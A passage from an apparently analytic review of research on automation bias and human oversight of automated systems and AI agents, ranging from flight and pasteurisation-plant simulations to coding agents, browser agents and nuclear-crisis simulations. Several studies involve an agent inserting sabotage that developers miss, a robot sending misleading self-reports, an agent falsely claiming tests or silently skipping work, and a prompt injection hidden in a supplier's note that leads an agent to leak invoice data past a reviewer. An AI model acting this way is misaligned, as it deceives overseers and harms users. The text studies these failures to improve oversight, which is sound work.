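In a second study with the same flight task, Skitka tested several remedies. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

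Participants again made both kinds of error. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. These averages are a little lower than in the first study, but they came from half as many flights, different students and, in some groups, extra training. The results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

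Telling people to check, giving them the "Verify" prompt and adding a second person made no detectable difference. Only the lesson about typical errors helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. One possible reason is that people can check a specific instruction but have no cue to look for an event that nobody announces.

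The result for pairs is less discouraging than it sounds. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. With 48 crews of each kind, the study could easily have missed an improvement of half an error per crew. It still suggests that an organisation can't count on a busy second reviewer to halve its errors.

### Whether expertise protects

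Professionals might do better than students, who have little practice and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, through simulated flights. The scenarios included automation failures that gave the pilots chances to make both kinds of error.

The pilots made such errors too. The researchers had told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it is weak evidence that employers should cultivate a sense of responsibility. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible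 and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel responsible might change little.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had never been there. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a false warning may later recall other signs of trouble that would have justified the shutdown. An investigator who relied on that account would conclude that the pilot had checked the warning. This is a good reason to record what the instruments showed and what the person did, in both simulations and real incidents.

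The experiment can't measure how much expertise helps because no students flew the same scenarios, but it does show that professional training doesn't remove automation bias altogether. According to Skitka, pilots working in pairs made the same kinds of error in a related NASA simulation, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Taking over a pasteurisation plant

Pilots in these studies could check the automation but mostly left it running. John Lee and Neville Moray studied when people switch automation off, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. Volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which had to heat a liquid enough to make it safe without spoiling it. Three parts of the plant each had an automatic controller, and the volunteers could switch any of them to manual control and back. Lee and Moray introduced faults, recorded every switch, and repeatedly asked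 the volunteers how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own manual control.

Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually as the plant ran well again, because it depended on the plant's recent history as well as its latest performance.

Whether operators took over depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the automation. They generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and switched to manual control when they trusted it less. For example, an operator who rated her trust in a controller at 4 out of 10 and her own skill at 3 would tend to leave it on, while a colleague who rated the same controller at 7 and himself at 9 would tend to take over. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual leanings accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers.

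A designer therefore can't correct reliance by correcting trust alone. The first operator might need more practice with the manual controls, and the second might need to see a record of his own mistakes. The comparison also requires a realistic manual option. A developer who asks an agent to write in a programming language she doesn't know can't switch to writing the code herself, so she may keep using an agent she distrusts. The high percentages from the plant, where everyone could work the controls, wouldn't necessarily hold for her.

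### The first failure

Until the automation first fails, an operator has seen only a system that works. If she notices the failure, she has a reason to start checking, though Lee and Moray's results suggest that her caution will fade as good performance resumes. Real supervisors of a reliable system may work for a long time before they see a failure, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure the effects of months of routine use.

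Most laboratory studies measure some mixture of how people behave before and after they first see the automation fail, since each participant meets several failures. Skitka reports totals across eight flights, so her averages don't show whether students checked more after the first wrong instruction. Her students also knew from the start that the aid was imperfect. People who hadn't been told this might well have missed more early failures.

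Studying how people respond to an automated partner's first failure requires many participants because each person can experience only one. If 20 of 40 people miss it, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 35% to 65%. Measuring how the failure affects later monitoring also requires a comparison group that reaches the same point in the task without seeing a failure, since practice or tiredness could also change how people check the automation. Some crisis simulations use a similar comparison, showing only some players an earlier AI failure before they receive the AI's advice.

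### Accepting a robot's findings blind

Researchers can also prevent people from checking a partner's work, to see how far they rely on its record and on what it tells them. In the online game in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021), a player and a robot search separate parts of a building for ten rounds. Gold stars add 100 points and red circles subtract 100. At the end of each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's findings to the team's score without seeing them first. If the player accepts the findings, the player can no longer search the area the robot covered. If the player discards them, the robot's points don't count, but the player can search that area later. Either way, the player then sees how the robot did.

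One version of the robot earned points in every round, and accepting all its findings would have added 1,700 points. Another lost points in every round, for a total of minus 1,400. From the end of the third round, some players also received messages from the robot. The good robot's messages warned that it would be inaccurate in the next round, while the bad robot's apologised and promised improvement.

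After the first message, the number of players who accepted the good robot's findings fell from 23 to 13, and the number who accepted the bad robot's findings rose from 10 to 18. Perkins and colleagues call the messages "trust calibration cues" and conclude that they can shift trust in the intended direction. But both messages were misleading, since neither robot's quality had changed, and they moved players away from the better choice. Players took about two rounds to start ignoring what the robot told them.

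The game therefore shows that a partner's statement about itself can briefly outweigh its record. How long this lasts must depend on how clear the record is. Here the robot's score was visible after every round and always had the same sign, so the messages were unusually easy to disprove. An agent that falsely reports having tested its code might mislead people for much longer. Perkins and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The groups also differed in size, so the raw numbers of players can't be read as acceptance rates.

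A blind choice keeps skill at inspecting the findings from affecting a player's decision, but it leaves out most of what an overseer does. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), which uses a similar game, acknowledges that players can't watch the robot search inefficiently or collect only harmful objects. It proposes a version in which the player and the robot discuss the search over live chat and the robot sometimes misguides the player. The aim is to compare how players lose trust when the robot performs badly and when it appears to act against its partner.

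### Two advisers and a delayed result

In the search game, players learn at once whether they chose well. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a game in which players have to work out afterwards what went wrong and which of two AI advisers to blame. The player commands a group of ships with five aircraft. One adviser recommends how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player makes a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each. An aircraft lasts at most two minutes after launch and can't be used again, so an early mistake can leave the carrier exposed later.

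Neither adviser always recommended the best available option. The defence adviser's advice was more damaging, as it favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. Players who defended late and gradually tended to score better, while the timing of attacks mattered less.

Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 players. After a bad result, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, even when they left their defence unchanged. They did this much less after a good result. Some players did change their defence, but after heavy losses players generally became more cautious, committing more aircraft to defence or sending them sooner. For most players this was the wrong direction. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players took a loss to mean they had too few defenders, and held aircraft back from the attack as a reserve.

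It is plausible that players blamed the wrong adviser, but the evidence is indirect. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in play, and the best strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games. A player could have delayed the attack for reasons unrelated to the attack adviser. Such misplaced blame would matter to anyone who supervises several agents whose work is combined before it is tested. If the combined program fails, a developer may restrict the wrong agent and leave the faulty one alone.

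The order of the games may also explain the effect. Bad results were most common in the hard games, and an easier game always followed a hard one, so players may partly have been adapting to a different opponent. The display also made learning harder because it showed every negative score as zero. Players could follow the damage during the game, but a narrow defeat and a disaster looked the same in the final result. Clearer scores might shrink the effect considerably.

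A more direct test would use one adviser that makes no errors and one with planted errors, then ask players after each game which one had given bad advice. Parakh and Feigh asked players whether each adviser had given a completely incorrect suggestion and how much they trusted that adviser, but left those answers out of their analysis.

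## Simulated work with AI agents that make planted mistakes

People who supervise AI agents usually have more time to check than the students in the flight task did. When a coding agent finishes, the developer can read the code, run it and ask the agent about it before accepting anything. Researchers studying this kind of supervision therefore want to know what people check as well as how often they catch errors.

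Most of these exercises now use a mock workplace with planted faults. An agent does a realistic task, such as adding a feature to a program. It does the task correctly in some runs and wrongly in others, and the participant decides whether to accept the result. The researcher records what the participant checked, whether they found and repaired the fault, and how confident they were. Finding and repairing need separate scores because some people notice a fault but fail to fix it.

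In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that someone had tampered with their agent, although three quarters felt confident that they could spot AI risks. But researchers choose the faults in such studies, so detection rates depend on how well hidden the faults are, how often they appear and whether participants suspect them.

### Silent and visible defects

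Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for their mock workplace because their twelve interviewees described lapses there most readily, and because researchers can objectively test whether code is correct. Several interviewees judged an agent's work mainly by whether the result seemed to run. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the person's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

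The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt at one task was correct, its first attempt at another had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and its first attempt at the third failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work. The researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, and showed them between rounds how their first three solutions had done.

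Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Visible failures have no comparable rate because participants could not hand in code that failed the checks. Participants readily noticed those failures, but the comment left them little to work out.

The 39% is an average over six very different faults. Nine of 12 participants fixed the easiest one, in a billing function. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, in a function that was supposed to merge overlapping class times. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. The average would have been much worse if all six faults had been as hard as that one.

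Success also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. By then participants had seen their results, and one suspected "a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is probably the better estimate of how often people succeed when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

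Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of whether they had missed a defect. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and 34 of the 43 missed defects came with a 4 or 5. Average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5 across the six tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Seeing their first-round results didn't make participants' confidence noticeably more accurate.

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running the code, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they fix the planted defect.

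Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than confidence, averaging 4.1 for the defects people caught and 3.5 for those they missed. They were useful mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who always gave high ratings didn't generally check more than others. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but part of that difference must be time spent fixing the defect. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Neither gaze nor pulse reliably indicated whether someone caught the defect.

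### Tests that cannot reveal the fault

The billing task shows how someone can test code without learning anything about its defect. The function should calculate what each member owes by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the faulty version also ignores refunds. Suppose a participant tests it with three examples.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
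|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

A participant who stops after the second test has seen two correct answers and tested one of the special cases in the instructions, so she has some reason to feel thorough. Only the third test reveals the problem, although she could also find it by reading the code.

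Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got towards finding and fixing silent defects. In 65 of the 71 tasks with such defects, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks, they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They failed to understand that evidence in five tasks, recognised the defect in the other 30, and fixed it in 26 of those. Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

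Participants did extra checks at about the same rate in both rounds, roughly 91%, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. A company that measured only how often people did these checks would have missed the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and overall participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. The apparent fading isn't yet a reliable finding, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

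An explicit warning doesn't always stop people from accepting malicious code. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage inserted by an agent. When a monitor displayed a warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Those developers could read the warning and carry on, whereas a failed check in the Python tasks blocked people from continuing.

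### Finding errors in an agent's record

An agent that browses the web leaves a trace, a record of the steps it took and the pages it saw. Reviewers have to work out from the trace whether the agent's answer is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising such agents. The agent made the errors itself, so they were more natural than planted ones but harder to match between conditions. For the two studies of finished work, the researchers selected runs whose answers they knew to be right or wrong. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

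In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three formats for summarizing an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent was wrong, participants judged its answer correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Participants used each format on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted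 a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent misread a page during one of them.

For the final study, the researchers added the specification to the trace and linked each requirement to the supporting evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

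| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

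People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface. People missed only 11 errors in each condition, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

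Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown based on the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. They suspect that these ticks added to people's false confidence. They also note that participants could use the web freely and often did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces.

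### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted problems in the websites instead of the agent. Twenty-two people each completed 16 tasks on sites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The researchers didn't tell them what the experiment was about.

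According to the paper's text, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent. But the paper's results table shows an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent, and in the other two, people did worse with the agent. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided with Operator. Each of these rates is based on about 11 people.

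Participants in the oversight condition watched a recording of Operator. They could pause it, and the researchers counted letting it play as approval and skipping the task as disagreement. The recording spared participants long waits and ensured that everyone saw the same behaviour. But it also prevented them from doing much of what an overseer normally does, such as unticking the box and letting Operator continue, taking over for one step, or finding out how the agent would respond to a correction.

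This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Participants who let the video play got Operator's result, and the researchers had chosen Operator because it was the best of six agents at avoiding manipulation. The only way to object was to end the task, which also avoided the manipulation. Tang and colleagues report that participants often ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, sometimes without identifying the manipulation. Every site was manipulative, so the experiment can't show how often such cautious people would abandon a harmless purchase.

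Participants also seemed to notice less of each page. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks with the agent, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one "did not even see other ones". A recording may exaggerate this effect because the viewer can't scroll or open another tab. Some of it should still carry over to live use, since a person watching an agent live also sees mainly the pages it opens.

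### Approving one action at a time

Sometimes a reviewer can't see what is wrong with an action by looking at that action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, and the file name looks harmless.

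The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
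| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it better may have helped, but the 95% interval for that last change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of four. Between the first interface and the last, pooled d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and reviewers became more willing to stop requests of either kind. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 such violations with each of the last two interfaces.

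Half of all requests in this experiment were violations, far more than a real reviewer would see. If one request in 1,000 were a violation and reviewers with the best interface behaved as they did here, they would wrongly stop about 140 legitimate requests for every violation, caught or missed. Real reviewers would probably become more lenient long before that, and would then miss more violations.

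Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

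The group that wrote rules did worst, blocking 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually and 54% for those with the AI filter. The difference from individual approval was statistically reliable, but the difference from the filter was not after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

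Yan's actions also show that a fault can be hard to define. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, including all 31 people in the rules group who received the prompt. The call went beyond the assignment, but many people might welcome it, whereas the refund error in the billing task is wrong whatever the user prefers. Even excluding the airport call, the groups differed. People asked to approve each action allowed 32% of the other unrequested actions, while people with rules allowed 61% of those they saw.

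### Reviewing plans and supervising several agents

A developer can also review an agent's plan before it writes any code. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about this, and six said they skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which can be sensible if the code is easy to undo. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

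The researchers then built a review tool that displays the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on any part of a plan. Sixteen developers used it for one task and an ordinary coding agent's plan mode for another. Reviewing and revising, including the time the agent spent on revisions, took an average of 18.0 minutes with the new tool and 8.2 with plan mode. Developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with the new tool, compared with six in plan mode. They reported more control, and 15 of the 16 said they understood the agent's intentions better. Their scores on a comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a real gain.

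Felder and colleagues planted no faults, so they can't say whether the extra ten minutes would have caught any. They found a silent failure by accident when they had agents carry out all 32 plans. One agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes, yet its code passed every test of the required behaviour.

Helping to make a plan may even make people worse at judging it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people who helped to plan had less well-calibrated trust in the result than people who received a plan automatically. Many participants also trusted the plans for high-risk tasks, though all of those plans began with flaws. On one task, however, involving people improved a plan that contained an error.

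The timing of checks also matters. If an agent makes a mistake in the third of 30 steps and nobody looks until the end, it may have to redo almost everything. Checking every step avoids that but takes a lot of the user's time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, the checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The saving depends on people recognising the mistake when the agent pauses, which Hossain's reviewers often failed to do even when the prompt came at exactly the right moment.

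People supervising several agents at once must also decide which one to check. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers six small programming jobs and 20 minutes to complete them with parallel agents. With a planning tool and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention, developers finished 63% more jobs per minute, and the largest number of agents they ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3. They didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

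The researchers left code review out of the task, so they didn't measure whether developers noticed mistakes. Flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that missed mistakes could be the main drawback of a busier screen. A follow-up could plant the same silent defect in one agent's work and vary how many other agents the developer has to watch.

### Ownership, colleagues and deadlines

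Some of these results should hold outside the laboratory because they don't depend on people's motivation. A test that doesn't include a refund can't reveal a refund error, however much the tester cares. The miss rates are much less likely to carry over, since nobody in a mock workplace has to use or maintain the code afterwards. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious.

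Ownership also gives people knowledge of a system. A developer who has maintained a billing system for three years may remember the last time refunds went wrong and test them first. The developers in the Waypoint experiment lacked this kind of knowledge because none of them had worked with the program before.

Colleagues hold some of the relevant knowledge too. One of Felder's interviewees described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A participant working alone on a short Python task can't ask colleagues about such constraints, but she also can't rely on them to read the code carefully in a later review.

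Deadlines probably have the opposite effect to ownership. Salerno and colleagues' practitioners said they gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information, while participants in the Python experiment could spend ten minutes on a single function. A researcher could easily add a time limit, or pay a bonus for correct code, and measure the effect on detection. Reproducing three years of looking after the same program would be much harder in a one- or two-hour session.

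## Crisis simulations in which an AI advises one person

An officer warned of incoming missiles may have only a few minutes to decide and no way to repeat the observation, whereas a developer who doubts an agent's work can run the code again. To study decisions like the officer's, researchers place one person in an invented emergency, show them some evidence and an AI's assessment of it, and ask for a decision before time runs out. In the most important round, the assessment conflicts with the evidence, so the decision gives some indication of which one the player relied on.

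### A false alarm in a nuclear crisis

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a similar position. Each person played five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds in each crisis to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Some indicators were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean North Korea had moved to secure channels before an attack.

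That leaves about four seconds per indicator, so a summary would help. Two of the three groups received one, a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it.

The first four crises served as training, and after each decision the players learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group, the AI's assessments roughly matched what happened all four times. For another, the AI reported an unreasonably high risk in one clearly low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. A third group saw the same indicators with no AI.

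Tao gives the launch rates as percentages. Only one set of whole numbers fits all three rates and the total of 113 players.

| Group | Players who launched | Launch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliable in all four earlier crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |

The reliable AI probably made people more willing to launch, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap between the first and last groups is 23 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 40. If two of the 11 people who launched had not done so, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

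Players with the reliable AI gave significantly higher risk estimates of their own than players without it, so the advice seems to have changed their beliefs as well as their actions. Across the simulation, players tended to launch once they put the risk at about 61%. The AI's figure of 67% was just above that, so anyone who adopted it would probably have launched. An AI that reported a 50% risk might have raised players' fears considerably without causing many more launches.

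### Learning from an earlier failure

Tao concludes that the earlier failure "inoculated" players against automation bias, and recommends simulated failures as part of training for nuclear operators. The group that saw the failure launched much less often than the group that didn't. It is less clear whether the failure removed the AI's influence entirely, because the true effect of an AI with one earlier failure, compared with having no AI, could be anything from 15 percentage points fewer launches to 14 points more.

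The earlier failure also closely resembled the test, because both times the AI raised the alarm while the indicators looked calm. Players may have learned to compare the AI's assessment with the evidence, or they may just have learned to ignore its alarms, which would be dangerous if a later alarm were right. To tell which they learned, a researcher would need a crisis in which the AI detects a real threat that most people miss in the indicators. Testing people again after several weeks would also help, because the operators of Lee and Moray's simulated plant gradually regained their trust after a fault.

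### The missing human adviser

The experiment doesn't show that people deferred to the AI because it was an AI. Unlike the other players, those with an AI received a second opinion and a recommendation to strike, and believed that both came from a machine. A human intelligence analyst who put the risk at 67% and recommended a strike might have persuaded just as many players. Tao acknowledges this and says that "automation bias" may then be the wrong explanation.

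If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing a human analyst with an equally accurate AI would not make them more deferential, and the organisation would need to train them to question advice from any source. If they defer to machines in particular, the replacement itself adds a risk.

Adding a comparison group with a human adviser still wouldn't show whether players relied on the AI more than its accuracy warranted. The AI used the same 25 indicators that players could see, but a player could reasonably think that it combined them better. Four good results are weak evidence for that belief, because a system that was right only half the time would still be right four times in a row once in every 16 attempts.

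### Whether the effect would be larger in a real crisis

Tao gives reasons why the real effect could be smaller. If people follow an AI mainly to save effort, they should make more effort when millions of lives depend on the decision. Senior decision-makers may also be more sceptical of AI than the players were, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The players were 27 years old on average. Of them, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% reported expertise in nuclear security.

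Other differences could make the effect larger. A real crisis would be more stressful and more complicated. A real system might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time, and its operators might have seen it work well for years.

The last two points seem especially important because they would weaken the protection the simulation gave its players. Every player could read all the evidence, and most of those with the reliable AI declined to launch. An officer who can't inspect the evidence has to rely on the system's record, on other sensors, or on a general sense that an attack is unlikely, and greater effort wouldn't help much if there were nothing more to read.

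### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a simpler task that does include a human adviser. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

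Each participant started with five practice pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten scored rounds followed. Participants had ten seconds per picture in the five easier rounds and seven seconds in the five harder ones, where one feature was completely hidden. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and then kept or changed the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, in otherwise identical words. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. About one round in nine had no advice and no chance to revise.

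People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They changed most often for the human analyst when the adviser was fully tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. An AI label didn't always make advice more persuasive, so a trusted human analyst could plausibly have led people to some of the launches in the nuclear simulation. This evidence is only indirect, because classifying an aircraft is very different from starting a war.

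Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how reliance on AI depends on a person's background in it, which they measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. They see this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

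The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake. In addition, three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the right-hand end of the curve depends on relatively few people. A better measure is the share of changes that were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling which advice to take.

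Another difficulty is that the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right. On a question with two possible answers, this made the advice no more accurate than a coin toss, even when it came from the adviser described as having had "extensive testing". Participants had no way of knowing this, so it was sensible for them to give more weight to the tested adviser, but doing so did not make their answers more accurate.

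### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets this same aircraft task. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in May 2025 for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong AI recommendation. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they did so 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so no one could make this mistake. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates a rate of 8.3% for cadets (interval about 4% to 12%) and 18.2% for the public (about 15% to 21%).

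This is good evidence that the two groups behaved differently, but not that military education was the reason. In the practice round, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't account for all of the difference in ability.

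Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, including their training in AI, may have helped. The cadets had a much stronger background in AI than the public, but in the model a person's AI background didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets answered three years later and were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. Any of these differences could have contributed.

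The result for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. But a person can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. Cadets who got 77% right in practice are unlikely to have been wrong that often in the easier rounds, even under time pressure.

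The explanation is probably that the figure for aversion includes many cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, although the AI should have disagreed with the cadet in only about half of them. The true rate of aversion could therefore be much lower. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

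As in the nuclear simulation, the AI's reputation affected how people treated it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was fully tested as when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets or to the 702 members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on test results is sensible if they are relevant and honestly reported, but it would not protect against a system that had not been tested under the conditions of a particular war.

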